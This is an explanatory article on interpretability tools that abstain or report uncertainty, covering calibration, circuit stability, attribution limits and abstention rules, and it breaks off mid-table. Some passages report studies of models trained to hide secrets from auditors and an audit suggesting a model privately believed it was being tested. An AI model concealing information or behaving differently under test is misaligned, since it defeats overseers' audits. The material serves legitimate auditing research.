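# Interpretability tools that report uncertainty or abstain

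## What does it mean for an interpretability tool to answer "undetermined"?

Interpretability is AI research into how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A network such as a large language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to produce an answer. People can't understand these numbers just by reading them, so researchers build tools that identify which input words or parts of the network matter for a given behaviour. The network under study is called the *target model*. The tool that explains it is separate and has its own errors.

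Most interpretability tools return an explanation every time someone runs them. *Explainability and uncertainty* (Salvi, Seoni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on medical AI, lists among the field's open problems that explanations often come without any measure of uncertainty and that readers may trust them too much. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes cases in which researchers obtained plausible-looking explanations from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing and contain no mechanism to explain. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a brain scanner and the standard statistics of the day found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. A tool that can abstain can instead report "undetermined", meaning that the available evidence supports neither a yes nor a no.

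An auditor may need to find out, before a language model goes on sale, whether it is hiding information. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built models that do this. One of them, a further-trained version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, gives advice that fits a female user but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Another gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Because the researchers planted the secrets, they can check whether an auditor's guess is right.

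### Five kinds of tool

*Attribution* methods give each feature of the input a score for its contribution to the output. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) sort the methods for images into three families. The first traces the output back to the pixels, usually through gradients, the second weighs the activations inside the network, and the third covers parts of the image and records how the output changes. Our auditor would use an attribution method to score the words of a user's question, then look for high scores on words that reveal the user's gender. The method would score every word even if none of them revealed it, and with the model of Cywiński and colleagues none need do so, because that model learned the user's gender in training.

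In *circuit discovery*, the researcher collects inputs on which the network shows the behaviour, treats the network as a graph of components and connections, and keeps only the parts that are necessary or sufficient for the behaviour (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026, *Certified Circuits*). The auditor would collect questions on which the user's gender changes the advice, and the circuit would be the small part of the network responsible for that change.

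A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites an activation as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active, then rebuilds the original from that list. Training penalises poor reconstruction and too much activity. The entries, called features, often match concepts a person can name. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses an autoencoder with 32,768 features for one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Cywiński and colleagues ranked features for their auditor by how strongly each one fired on the suspect conversation, giving lower scores to features that fire on almost everything.

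A *probe* is a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. The auditor would record activations from conversations with users whose gender is known, train the probe on them, and apply it to the suspect model. A probe shows that the activations encode the property, but not whether the network uses it, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out.

*Activation verbalisers* are language models that describe another model's activations in words. One of the two main forms, the activation oracle, takes activations together with a question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions and tasks that involved predicting neighbouring text. The auditor feeds in activations from the suspect model and asks for the secret word.

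A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and they reward descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that these tools use ordinary English where sparse autoencoders use a learned dictionary whose entries are labeled later.

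Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where descriptions suggested that the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The descriptions can also contain invented details, such as a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a state merely registering an artificial-looking prompt would respond to the auditors' checks in the same way as a belief about being tested. The checks therefore leave it undetermined which of the two the model had.

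### Uncertainty about the output, uncertainty about the explanation

A target model's uncertainty about its output does not imply that a tool is uncertain about its explanation, or vice versa. An audited model may deny knowing the user's gender with near-total confidence while every tool applied to its activations gives an unclear result. Conversely, a model may give two words equal probability for reasons that a tool identifies clearly.

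Much of the work that combines explanation with uncertainty deals only with uncertainty in the model's output. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) starts from a prediction interval, a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability, and measures how much each input feature contributes to the interval's width or bounds. The method retrains the model on different subsets of the features, measures the interval each time, and divides the difference between the interval with all features and the interval with none among the features. Suppose a forecast of a house price has an interval 160,000 wide with no features and 100,000 wide with all of them. The method might attribute −40,000 of the change to location and −20,000 to floor area. A reader learns how much each feature narrowed the interval, but gets no error bar on the −40,000.

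The paper does bound one error in such figures, the error from sampling subsets of features instead of trying them all. It also computes the shares under two rules and treats disagreement between them as a sign that a case needs more attention. This is an informal step towards reporting uncertainty about the explanation.

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) goes further and withholds an attribution when the target model has had too little training on similar inputs. The user learns about this lack of training instead of receiving an explanation. The rule is sensible for one cause of bad explanations, but it checks only the target model, so it would still report an unstable attribution on an input that the model handles easily. To judge the explanation itself, a reader needs intervals on the feature contributions as well as on the prediction. *Beyond Explaining Predictions*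 (2026) finds this combination in earlier work.

### Yes, no and undetermined

In the literature on selective prediction, *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines a selective classifier as a pair of functions (f, g). The function f produces an answer, and the system outputs f(x) if g(x) = 1 and "don't know" if g(x) = 0. A tool of this form can therefore answer a yes-or-no question about a target model with "yes", "no" or "don't know".

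The circuit method of Anani and colleagues runs circuit discovery on many random subsets of the researcher's examples and counts how often each component appears in the circuit. For example, with 100 runs and a threshold of 80%, a component that appears in 93 runs is in the circuit, and one that appears in only 4 is out because it is absent from 96. A component that appears in 55 runs meets the threshold for neither inclusion nor exclusion, so the tool abstains on it. This example leaves out the extra margin that the method keeps for sampling error. The pixel method of Anani and colleagues applies the same rule to images with random noise added, and marks each pixel as important, unimportant or undecided.

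In this scheme, "no" is a finding that needs its own evidence. Many tools report only "found" and "not found", so readers can easily mistake "not found" for "no". Enkhbayar tested 512 sparse autoencoder features for a link to the sentiment of film reviews, selected 129, and concluded that about three quarters of the features carry no relevant signal. The test limits how many features are selected in error, but it doesn't show that the other 383 carry no signal, so "undetermined" would be the accurate label for them. The same mistake matters more when an auditor reports "no hidden information" because a tool listed nothing.

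The amount of evidence a tool should require before answering yes or no depends on how harmful errors and abstentions are. When both harms are known, Chow's rule determines how to trade one off against the other.

### Calibration and separation

Many tools attach a confidence to each answer and abstain below a threshold. Two properties of that confidence matter.

A tool is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be correct. Suppose the auditor tries a tool on 100 models with planted secrets. The tool gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 answers at 60% confidence, of which 30 are right. The tool is well calibrated at 60% but overconfident at 90%, because only 80% of those answers are right.

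*Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses such gaps into one number. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = (50/100) × |0.90 − 0.80| + (50/100) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.05.

Zero is perfect.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a tool gives three right answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with confidences of 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation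 and 0.5 means none.

A tool can be perfectly calibrated and still fail to separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. Suppose it reports 70% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 70 right. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every answer has the same confidence. This confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain. With a threshold of 65%, the tool answers every question and is wrong 30% of the time, and with a threshold of 75%, it answers none.

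A tool can also be poorly calibrated but still separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If it gives its 70 right answers a confidence of 0.99 and its 30 wrong ones 0.95, the AUROC is 1. Its average confidence is 0.978 but its accuracy is 0.70, so the ECE is 0.278 when all the answers fall in one bin. These confidences are very misleading as probabilities, but rejecting answers below a threshold of 0.97 removes every error.

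*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports both measures for this reason. For an oracle on Gemma-2-9B, confidence taken from the probability of a freely written answer had an ECE of 0.037 and an AUROC of 0.666, while confidence from scoring a fixed list of candidate words had an ECE of 0.090 and an AUROC of 0.922. Choosing by calibration error alone would favour the first method, which is much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Poor calibration is also easier to fix, because one can rescale the scores using labelled examples. Rescaling cannot fix a low AUROC, which depends on the order of the scores, because it leaves that order unchanged.

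### Two meanings of "coverage"

Papers on abstention use the word "coverage" in two established senses. Geifman and El-Yaniv use it for the share of cases on which the system gives an answer. In conformal prediction, a family of methods that put statistically valid ranges or sets around predictions, coverage is the probability that the range or set contains the true value. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) define it this way in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. In *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Xu, Guo and Wei (2025) need both ideas in a single method and call both coverage.

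From here on, *answer rate* means the share of questions on which the tool commits to an answer. A tool that names the secret word for 60 of 100 models and abstains on the rest has an answer rate of 60%, regardless of its accuracy. A *coverage guarantee* is a lower bound on the probability that a reported set or interval contains the true value. A tool that lists candidate words for every model, and includes the secret word at least 90% of the time, has a coverage guarantee of 90%, though some of its lists may be too long to be useful.

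The two quantities become linked once somebody limits how long a list may be. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a rule that counts any list above a chosen size as an abstention. The rule is practical, but a coverage guarantee does not automatically hold for the lists that remain, because it is an average over all cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that coverage may be far lower on selected cases. Suppose 90 of 100 lists contain the secret word, and the auditor keeps only the 40 shortest, which include all ten misses. Coverage then falls from 90% to 75% (30 of 40) on the lists the auditor reads.

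### Four different promises

Tools that report uncertainty come with four main types of guarantee. All four include a percentage or a probability, so they are easy to confuse, but they differ in what is random and in what would invalidate them. In the table, selective risk is the error rate among the questions the tool answered, and the numbers are examples.

| Promise | What the auditor may say | What is random | What counts as a violation |
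|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage guarantee | "The list contains the secret word with probability at least 90%." | The calibration cases and the new case | Over many repetitions with fresh calibration cases and a fresh new case, the list misses the word more than 10% of the time. A single miss is no violation. |
| Bounded selective risk | "Of the answers the tool gives, at most 2% are wrong, and we are 99.9% confident of this bound." | The labelled sample that sets the threshold | The true error rate on answered questions exceeds 2% for more than one such sample in 1,000. A single wrong answer is no violation. |
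| Stability certificate | "This component stays in the circuit under any five changes to the examples." | Only the tool's own random subsampling; the changes are worst-case | Some set of five or fewer changes reverses the decision, and this happens in more than the small share of runs that the stated confidence allows. |
| Bounded false discovery rate | "Lists made this way contain at most 10% false features on average." | The labelled data and any random numbers in the procedure | The average share of false features, over many repetitions, exceeds 10%. One list with 20% false features is no violation. |

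Setting the false discovery rate at 10% limits the average share of false discoveries over repeated analyses, but the share in a single analysis can be higher. Even researchers who apply these methods can confuse the two. Enkhbayar set the rate at 10% and suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", but that list may contain five false features or thirty.

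The promises also have different requirements. For a coverage guarantee or a bound on selective risk, the auditor needs cases with known answers, which here means models with planted secrets that resemble the suspect model. The false discovery procedure that Enkhbayar used requires both texts labelled for the property in question and an adequate statistical model of how the features vary together.

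A stability certificate requires no known answers, and it does not establish that the finding is true. If every question in the auditor's dataset happens to mention a husband, components that respond to the word "husband" may enter the circuit in nearly every run. The certificate for those components would be valid, but the auditor would still not have found where the model stores the secret.

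## Why can an explanation of a model be undetermined?

An auditor who searches twice for the circuit behind a behaviour may get two different circuits. Chance may have affected the search, or the auditor may have changed the examples or the settings. The target model may also contain several circuits that do the same job. The auditor needs to know which of these caused the difference, because more computation removes some kinds of uncertainty, more data removes others, and some remain however long the tool runs.

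| Cause | Does more computation help? | Does more data help? | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise inside the method | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Dependence on the example set | No | Yes, it pins down the average | Real differences between inputs |
| Dependence on the analyst's settings | No | No | The analyst must justify one setting or report the range |
| Several explanations that fit equally well | Only if it pays for a new kind of experiment | No | Ties that no available experiment breaks |
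| Queries on inputs the target model never met | No | Partly, through recalibration on labelled examples | The inputs are still unfamiliar |
| Computation that the tool's vocabulary does not express | Partly, through a larger vocabulary | Partly | An unexplained remainder |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* groups variation across random seeds, datasets and settings as "estimation error". The table separates these three sources of variation because their remedies differ.

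### Noise, examples and settings

SHAP, a widely used attribution method, scores each feature by how much the model's output changes when that feature is added to or removed from different subsets of the input. Trying every subset takes too long when there are more than a few features, so the software samples subsets at random, and two runs give slightly different scores. Using four times as many samples halves the sampling error, and trying all subsets removes it.

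Circuit discovery also relies on shortcuts. To score an edge (a connection between two components), a researcher replaces the value passing through it with the value from an altered input and records how much the output changes. Doing this exactly takes two model runs per edge for each input. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, so 100 inputs would need about 6.5 million runs. Most researchers instead estimate all the scores at once from gradients.

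Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much variation this shortcut adds. When they scored the edges of GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's score across inputs was often about half its mean. With a common gradient method, it often exceeded the mean. Exact computation removes the extra variation, but the rest reflects real differences in how much an edge matters from one input to another.

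A circuit can be treated as a statistical estimate. Each edge has a true average effect over all inputs that show the behaviour, and the researcher estimates it from a limited dataset. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 inputs give the average to within about 5% (one standard error), and 10,000 inputs to within 0.5%. The search keeps the edges with high estimated effects and drops the others, so a small error can move an edge near the cut-off in or out of the circuit.

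Méloux and colleagues tested how much this matters in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using three standard tasks, such as making a verb agree with its noun. They drew 100 new datasets from the original examples with replacement and reran the whole search on each. They then compared every pair of circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The mean was 0.561, so two typical circuits of 20 edges would share about 14. The circuits' predictions also differed from the full model's on 44% of inputs on average, so many were poor explanations as well as unstable ones.

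Overlap was higher when the researchers paraphrased the prompts (0.799) or generated fresh datasets of the same kind (0.790). They infer that the general mechanism is more robust to rewording than to sampling. The gap is puzzling, though, since fresh datasets of the same size should vary about as much as resampled ones. The Jaccard index also counts all edges equally, so it could miss a stable core surrounded by minor edges that vary.

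More data cannot settle which settings to use. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on the instruction-tuned Llama model, using one task in which the model must name a later year than the one in the prompt. Six combinations produced circuits with an error of 19% or 20%, but these circuits had between 10 and 28 edges, and one had an overlap of only 0.086 with the median circuit. An analyst therefore cannot use the error rate to choose among the six.

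Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would make the same statement about a model in the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires. The experiment covered 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small, for the task of identifying who receives something in a sentence, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about which layers contribute most and how many components take part. Two randomly chosen statements differed 73% of the time. In the most common statement (41%), the early layers contributed most, and in the next most common (28%), the late layers did.

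Part of this disagreement is only about circuit size. When Mahale compared only the layers of equally sized circuits, 27% of pairs still disagreed, against 38% for random circuits. The circuits therefore carry some information, but two analysts could still contradict each other. Fixing the random seed, which selects the prompts, made almost no difference. The study covers one model and one task.

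Some settings also change what an analysis measures. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) selected 12 neurons in a small model that picks a country's capital from two options. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the neurons have nearly the same values on every question. The model depends on their signal, but there is no evidence that the signal carries information about the particular country. Whether the neurons are "important" is undetermined until the analyst says whether "important" means that the model depends on them or that they carry this information.

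### Several explanations that fit equally well

More than one explanation may pass every test, even with exact scores, every possible input and fixed settings. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data would determine a single value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, using networks small enough to check every candidate circuit.

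Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers listed every possible circuit, ran each on its own, and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' activations. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.

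The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". A candidate algorithm passes if changing one of its intermediate values has the same effect as changing the matching neurons. The researchers tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each, so two different algorithms passed a strict causal test on the same network.

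Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer readings, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces such ties between explanations to two sources. In *underspecification*, the evidence is too weak to separate the candidates, and narrowing the class of allowed explanations helps. In *overdetermination*, the network has several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour. Suppose an output appears whenever component A or component B is active, and both are active. Either component alone reproduces the output, and removing only one changes nothing. Removing both shows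 that the correct explanation is "A or B", which a circuit containing only one of them doesn't express.

Pretrained language models have such alternatives too. Yavuz gave three small models questions that need two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and then to the answer, Scar. Copying in the values that 12 selected neurons had on the simpler question "Who is the main character?" often made the model prefer Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. In those cases, a report that these 12 neurons produce the change would be true but misleading, because not all 12 are needed.

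*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that some very different circuits, or sets of edges, must produce nearly the same output, because the number of possible circuits grows so fast with the size of the model. If the model's preferred answer has a clear lead, the small difference in output does not change that answer. The proof does not show how often a search will find such circuits.

Researchers still disagree about whether different circuits amount to different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters can differ in structure but be interchangeable in function. In that case, a tool could abstain on a circuit's exact edges and still report what the circuit does. Mahale, however, found that the circuits in GPT-2 small agreed in function barely more than by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance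 and 1 is perfect agreement). Both results may hold, because the Pythia work varied the inputs for a fixed task, while Mahale also varied the settings.

### One attribution, opposite behaviours

A related problem with attributions is that two models can receive the same score for a feature and respond to that feature in opposite ways. Suppose two bank models approve loans by income alone. Both give a 20% chance of approval at a baseline income of €20,000 and 50% at the applicant's income of €50,000, so the attribution to income is +0.3 in both. The chance rises steadily with income in one model, but in the other it climbs to 70% at €40,000 and then falls, so the applicant would do better with a lower income.

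Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on a set of baseline inputs.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score is what its own function would receive alone.

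SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can take a continuous range of values around the input, and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this requirement, but linear models do not.

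The proof starts from a model that rises near the input and changes it only far away. This shifts the average over the baseline, and with it the attribution, to any chosen number. The same can be done with a model that falls near the input, so the two end up with identical attributions. For any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between "rising" and "falling", let specificity be its lowest chance of being right over all rising models, and sensitivity its lowest chance over all falling ones. Then

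specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 and 0.5, so no such rule can guarantee anything better.

This is a worst-case result, and in practice training might favour models on which attributions work. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions revealed either the direction of a feature's effect or whether the feature had much effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that scoring whole groups of features can avoid it.

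Taking more samples for SHAP does not help here, but testing the model directly can answer a question that the attribution alone leaves undetermined. A user who wants to know whether a feature matters near an input can vary that feature and watch the output. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, with ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs of the model would detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time and never report one that is absent.

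### Queries on inputs the target model never met

Few models are trained on photographs with most of the pixels blacked out, so the probabilities they give for such photographs, which SHAP and similar methods use, may be unreliable. Suppose a classifier gives a 99% probability that a photograph shows a bee, and 80% once the bee's wings are hidden. If it is right on only 40% of photographs with that much hidden, the fall from 99% to 80% greatly understates how much the hidden pixels matter.

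Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, found this miscalibration in every image and tabular model they tested, to varying degrees. They also show how it distorts explanations. If one measures the value of a set of features by how much they improve the model's predictions, then

measured value = bias of the empty baseline + information about the true label − calibration error.

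The information term is what the user wants. A badly calibrated model makes useful features look less useful than they are.

Their remedy, ReCalX, builds on *temperature scaling*, which divides a model's raw scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. If the raw scores for two classes are 2 and 0, T = 1 gives probabilities of 88% and 12%, and T = 2 gives 73% and 27%, with the classes in the same order. ReCalX groups masked inputs into levels by the share of features hidden and fits a separate T for each level. In the main experiments, Decker and colleagues used 200 labelled examples, each masked in ten ways at every level.

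The separate temperatures are essential. For a vision transformer with pixels set to zero, the worst calibration error across masking levels was 0.262. A single temperature fitted on ordinary images raised it to 0.306, while ReCalX cut it to 0.008. ReCalX also made explanations more stable under tiny changes to the image for all four image models. Its explanations identified useful features better too. On an electricity price dataset, removing the top three features in the ReCalX ranking and retraining raised the model's loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the original ranking.

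The theoretical support is weaker for explanations of a single prediction. Decker and colleagues bound the mean squared gap between the actual explanation and the one a calibrated model would give, but at 95% confidence one term of the bound alone is about 4.9. The gap between two sets of Shapley values for a probability can never exceed 4, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible gap. The support for ReCalX on individual inputs therefore comes from the experiments. Calibration is also an average over many inputs, so a calibrated model can still give a misleading probability for a particular masked photograph.

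### What the tool's vocabulary leaves out

A tool that explains a model in terms of a fixed list of features can't describe a computation that uses something outside that list. Most tools don't report this gap, but the attribution graphs in Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) show it.

The method trains a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate part of each layer of the target model with features that people can interpret. On its own, the best version for an 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original only half the time. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add back the difference between the real and the imitated values, so that the outputs match exactly. Each correction appears in the graph as an *error node*. It has arrows going out, because it affects later steps, but none coming in, because the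 features don't explain where it came from.

Two scores summarise the gap. *Completeness* is the share of input to the important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The stricter *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the words of the prompt. One representative graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Simplifying a graph for human readers lowers the scores because the removed nodes count as errors. For one prompt, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 reduced completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

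On some prompts, the graph leaves nearly everything unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. An auditor reading this graph should report the cause of the refusal as undetermined. Larger transcoders reduce the error, but even one with 30 million features left a reconstruction error of about 22% on Haiku.

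Error nodes mark only one kind of gap. The method takes as given which earlier words the model draws information from, known as its attention. When Haiku completes a sentence with "Aunt Sally" because the name appeared earlier, the graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. No error node marks this omission, so a graph with a high completeness score can still miss the main step.

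### Varying what should not matter

These causes suggest a test in which the auditor changes things that should not affect the finding, such as the random seed, the sample of examples, the wording of the prompts, or the choice between equally defensible settings. If the finding changes, the answer is "undetermined". For circuits, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring at least 100 resampled datasets and a mean overlap above 0.8 before calling a circuit stable. The average circuit in their resampling test falls well short of that overlap. Anani and colleagues apply the test to each component separately.

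Before looking at the results, the auditor has to decide which changes should not affect the finding. Paraphrasing a question is one such change if the finding concerns the question's meaning. Setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with those from other inputs are not interchangeable, because they test different claims.

A finding can pass the test and still be wrong, as with a stability certificate. The 12 neurons that Yavuz selected for the capital questions had almost the same effects when the questions were rephrased, and a similar effect on ten new questions. The conclusion that these neurons store facts about capitals would be very stable but unsupported. Exact SHAP values are stable too, and would give the loan applicant +0.3 every time without showing whether a higher income helps. A circuit search that always breaks ties the same way would return the same one of the 85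 XOR circuits on every run.

Other checks can catch some of these errors. The auditor can exclude parts of the first circuit from the search and see whether it finds another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, and reports that for probes this removes some false findings and makes others look much weaker.

The test can also make a tool abstain too often. If several circuits are interchangeable, the list of edges will change from run to run even though the auditor's main conclusion (for example, that the model uses the user's gender to choose its advice) stays the same. The auditor should then report that the edges are undetermined but that the model does use gender.

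## When is abstaining better than answering?

A wrong answer from an interpretability tool can mislead an auditor, but an abstention means somebody must investigate by other means. C. K. Chow showed how to balance errors against abstentions in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The paper is about pattern recognition, but its argument applies to any tool that assigns a probability to each possible answer.

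### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs d. If a manual investigation costs €2,000 and a wrong answer does €10,000 of damage, then d = 0.2. The tool examines some evidence x and gives each possible answer k a *posterior* probability P(k | x), the probability that k is right given that evidence. The rule then takes three steps to derive:

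1. The answer k is wrong with probability 1 − P(k | x), so this is its expected cost.
2. The cheapest answer is the one with the largest posterior, p_max. Its expected cost is 1 − p_max.
3. Abstaining costs d, so the tool should answer when 1 − p_max ≤ d, or equivalently when

p_max ≥ 1 − d.

The rule picks the cheaper option in every single case, so it also gives the lowest average cost.

Suppose a tool gives three candidate secret words probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. If the penalty is d = 0.2 for abstaining and 1 for a wrong answer, the threshold for answering is 0.8. The tool should abstain, because answering has an expected penalty of 0.30 and abstaining has a penalty of 0.20. If more evidence raises the leading word's probability to 0.85, the expected penalty for answering falls to 0.15, so the tool should answer. On a yes-or-no question, one answer always has a probability of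 at least 0.5, so abstaining can be better only if d is below 0.5.

This version of the rule weights all errors equally, although in a safety audit a missed secret is usually worse than a false alarm.

Chow also found that the error rate follows from how often the system abstains. Suppose d rises from 0.10 to 0.11 and the tool answers an extra 2% of cases. The largest posterior in each of these cases lies between 0.89 and 0.90, so between 10% and 11% of the new answers are wrong, which adds about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate. Adding up these increases gives the whole error rate without any labelled examples.

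All of this depends on correct posteriors. The overconfident tool in the first section was right on only 80% of the answers it gave at 90% confidence. Under Chow's rule with d = 0.15, this tool answers at 90% confidence because its apparent chance of error, 0.10, is below d. Its actual chance of error is 0.20, which is above d, so it should have abstained.

### Trading answers for accuracy

People often can't put a number on how bad an error or an abstention is. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver. It is often easier to choose the highest acceptable error rate and then answer as many questions as possible within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) treats this as a separate problem from Chow's, with its own optimal strategy.

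The framework for this approach comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. In the notation of the first section, where g(x) is 1 if the tool answers and 0 if it abstains,

selective risk = average of (error × g(x)) / average of g(x).

The denominator is the answer rate.

A curve of selective risk against answer rate shows the risk at each threshold. Suppose a tool answers ten questions, and its sixth, ninth and tenth most confident answers are wrong. If it gives only its top five answers, it makes no errors. Its selective risk is 1/6 (17%) with six answers, 1/8 (12.5%) with eight and 3/10 (30%) with all ten. The curve can therefore fall as well as rise as the tool answers more questions, and an auditor who can accept a 15% error rate should take eight answers rather than six.

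El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the end of the curve where the risk is zero. Their tool answers only where every candidate rule that fits the training examples gives the same answer. If the labels contain no noise and the true rule is among the candidates, the tool never makes an error. With a finite number of candidates, the guaranteed upper limit on the share of abstentions is inversely proportional to the number of training examples. With infinitely many candidates there is no such limit, and in bad cases the tool must abstain on everything.

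For linear classifiers, which include most probes, the strategy can be applied by adding the new case to the training data, first labelled "yes" and then labelled "no". If a flat boundary can separate the classes both times, the candidate classifiers disagree about the case and the probe abstains. With 1,000 training examples and activations of 4,096 numbers each, a flat boundary can separate almost any labelling, so the probe would abstain nearly every time. A probe for a language model therefore has to accept some risk of error to be useful.

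### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

An error rate measured on a small labelled sample may be low by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, *selection with guaranteed risk*, accounts for this. It takes a finished tool, a confidence score, a labelled calibration set, a target risk and a permitted chance of failure δ. It sorts the calibration cases by confidence, then uses binary search to find the lowest threshold that meets the target, which takes about log₂ m steps for m cases.

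At each step the procedure counts the cases above the threshold, n, and the errors among them, e. It then finds the error rate b at which e or fewer errors would be just improbable enough:

Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / (number of steps).

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The value b serves as an upper bound on the true error rate because so few errors would be very unlikely if the rate were higher. Dividing δ by the number of steps corrects for trying several thresholds. When there are no errors, the formula reduces to b = 1 − (δ / steps)^(1/n).

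Suppose an auditor has 100 models with planted secrets, wants at most 10% wrong answers, and accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. The search takes seven steps, so each step allows a failure chance of 0.05/7, or about 0.0071. The tool's 60th most confident answer is its first error, and three more errors come between the 63rd and the 75th.

| Step | Answers accepted | Errors | Upper bound on risk | Next move |
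|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 9.4% | Accept more |
| 2 | 75 | 4 | 15.3% | Accept fewer |
| 3 | 62 | 1 | 10.8% | Accept fewer |
| 4 | 56 | 0 | 8.4% | Accept more |
| 5 | 59 | 0 | 8.0% | Accept more |
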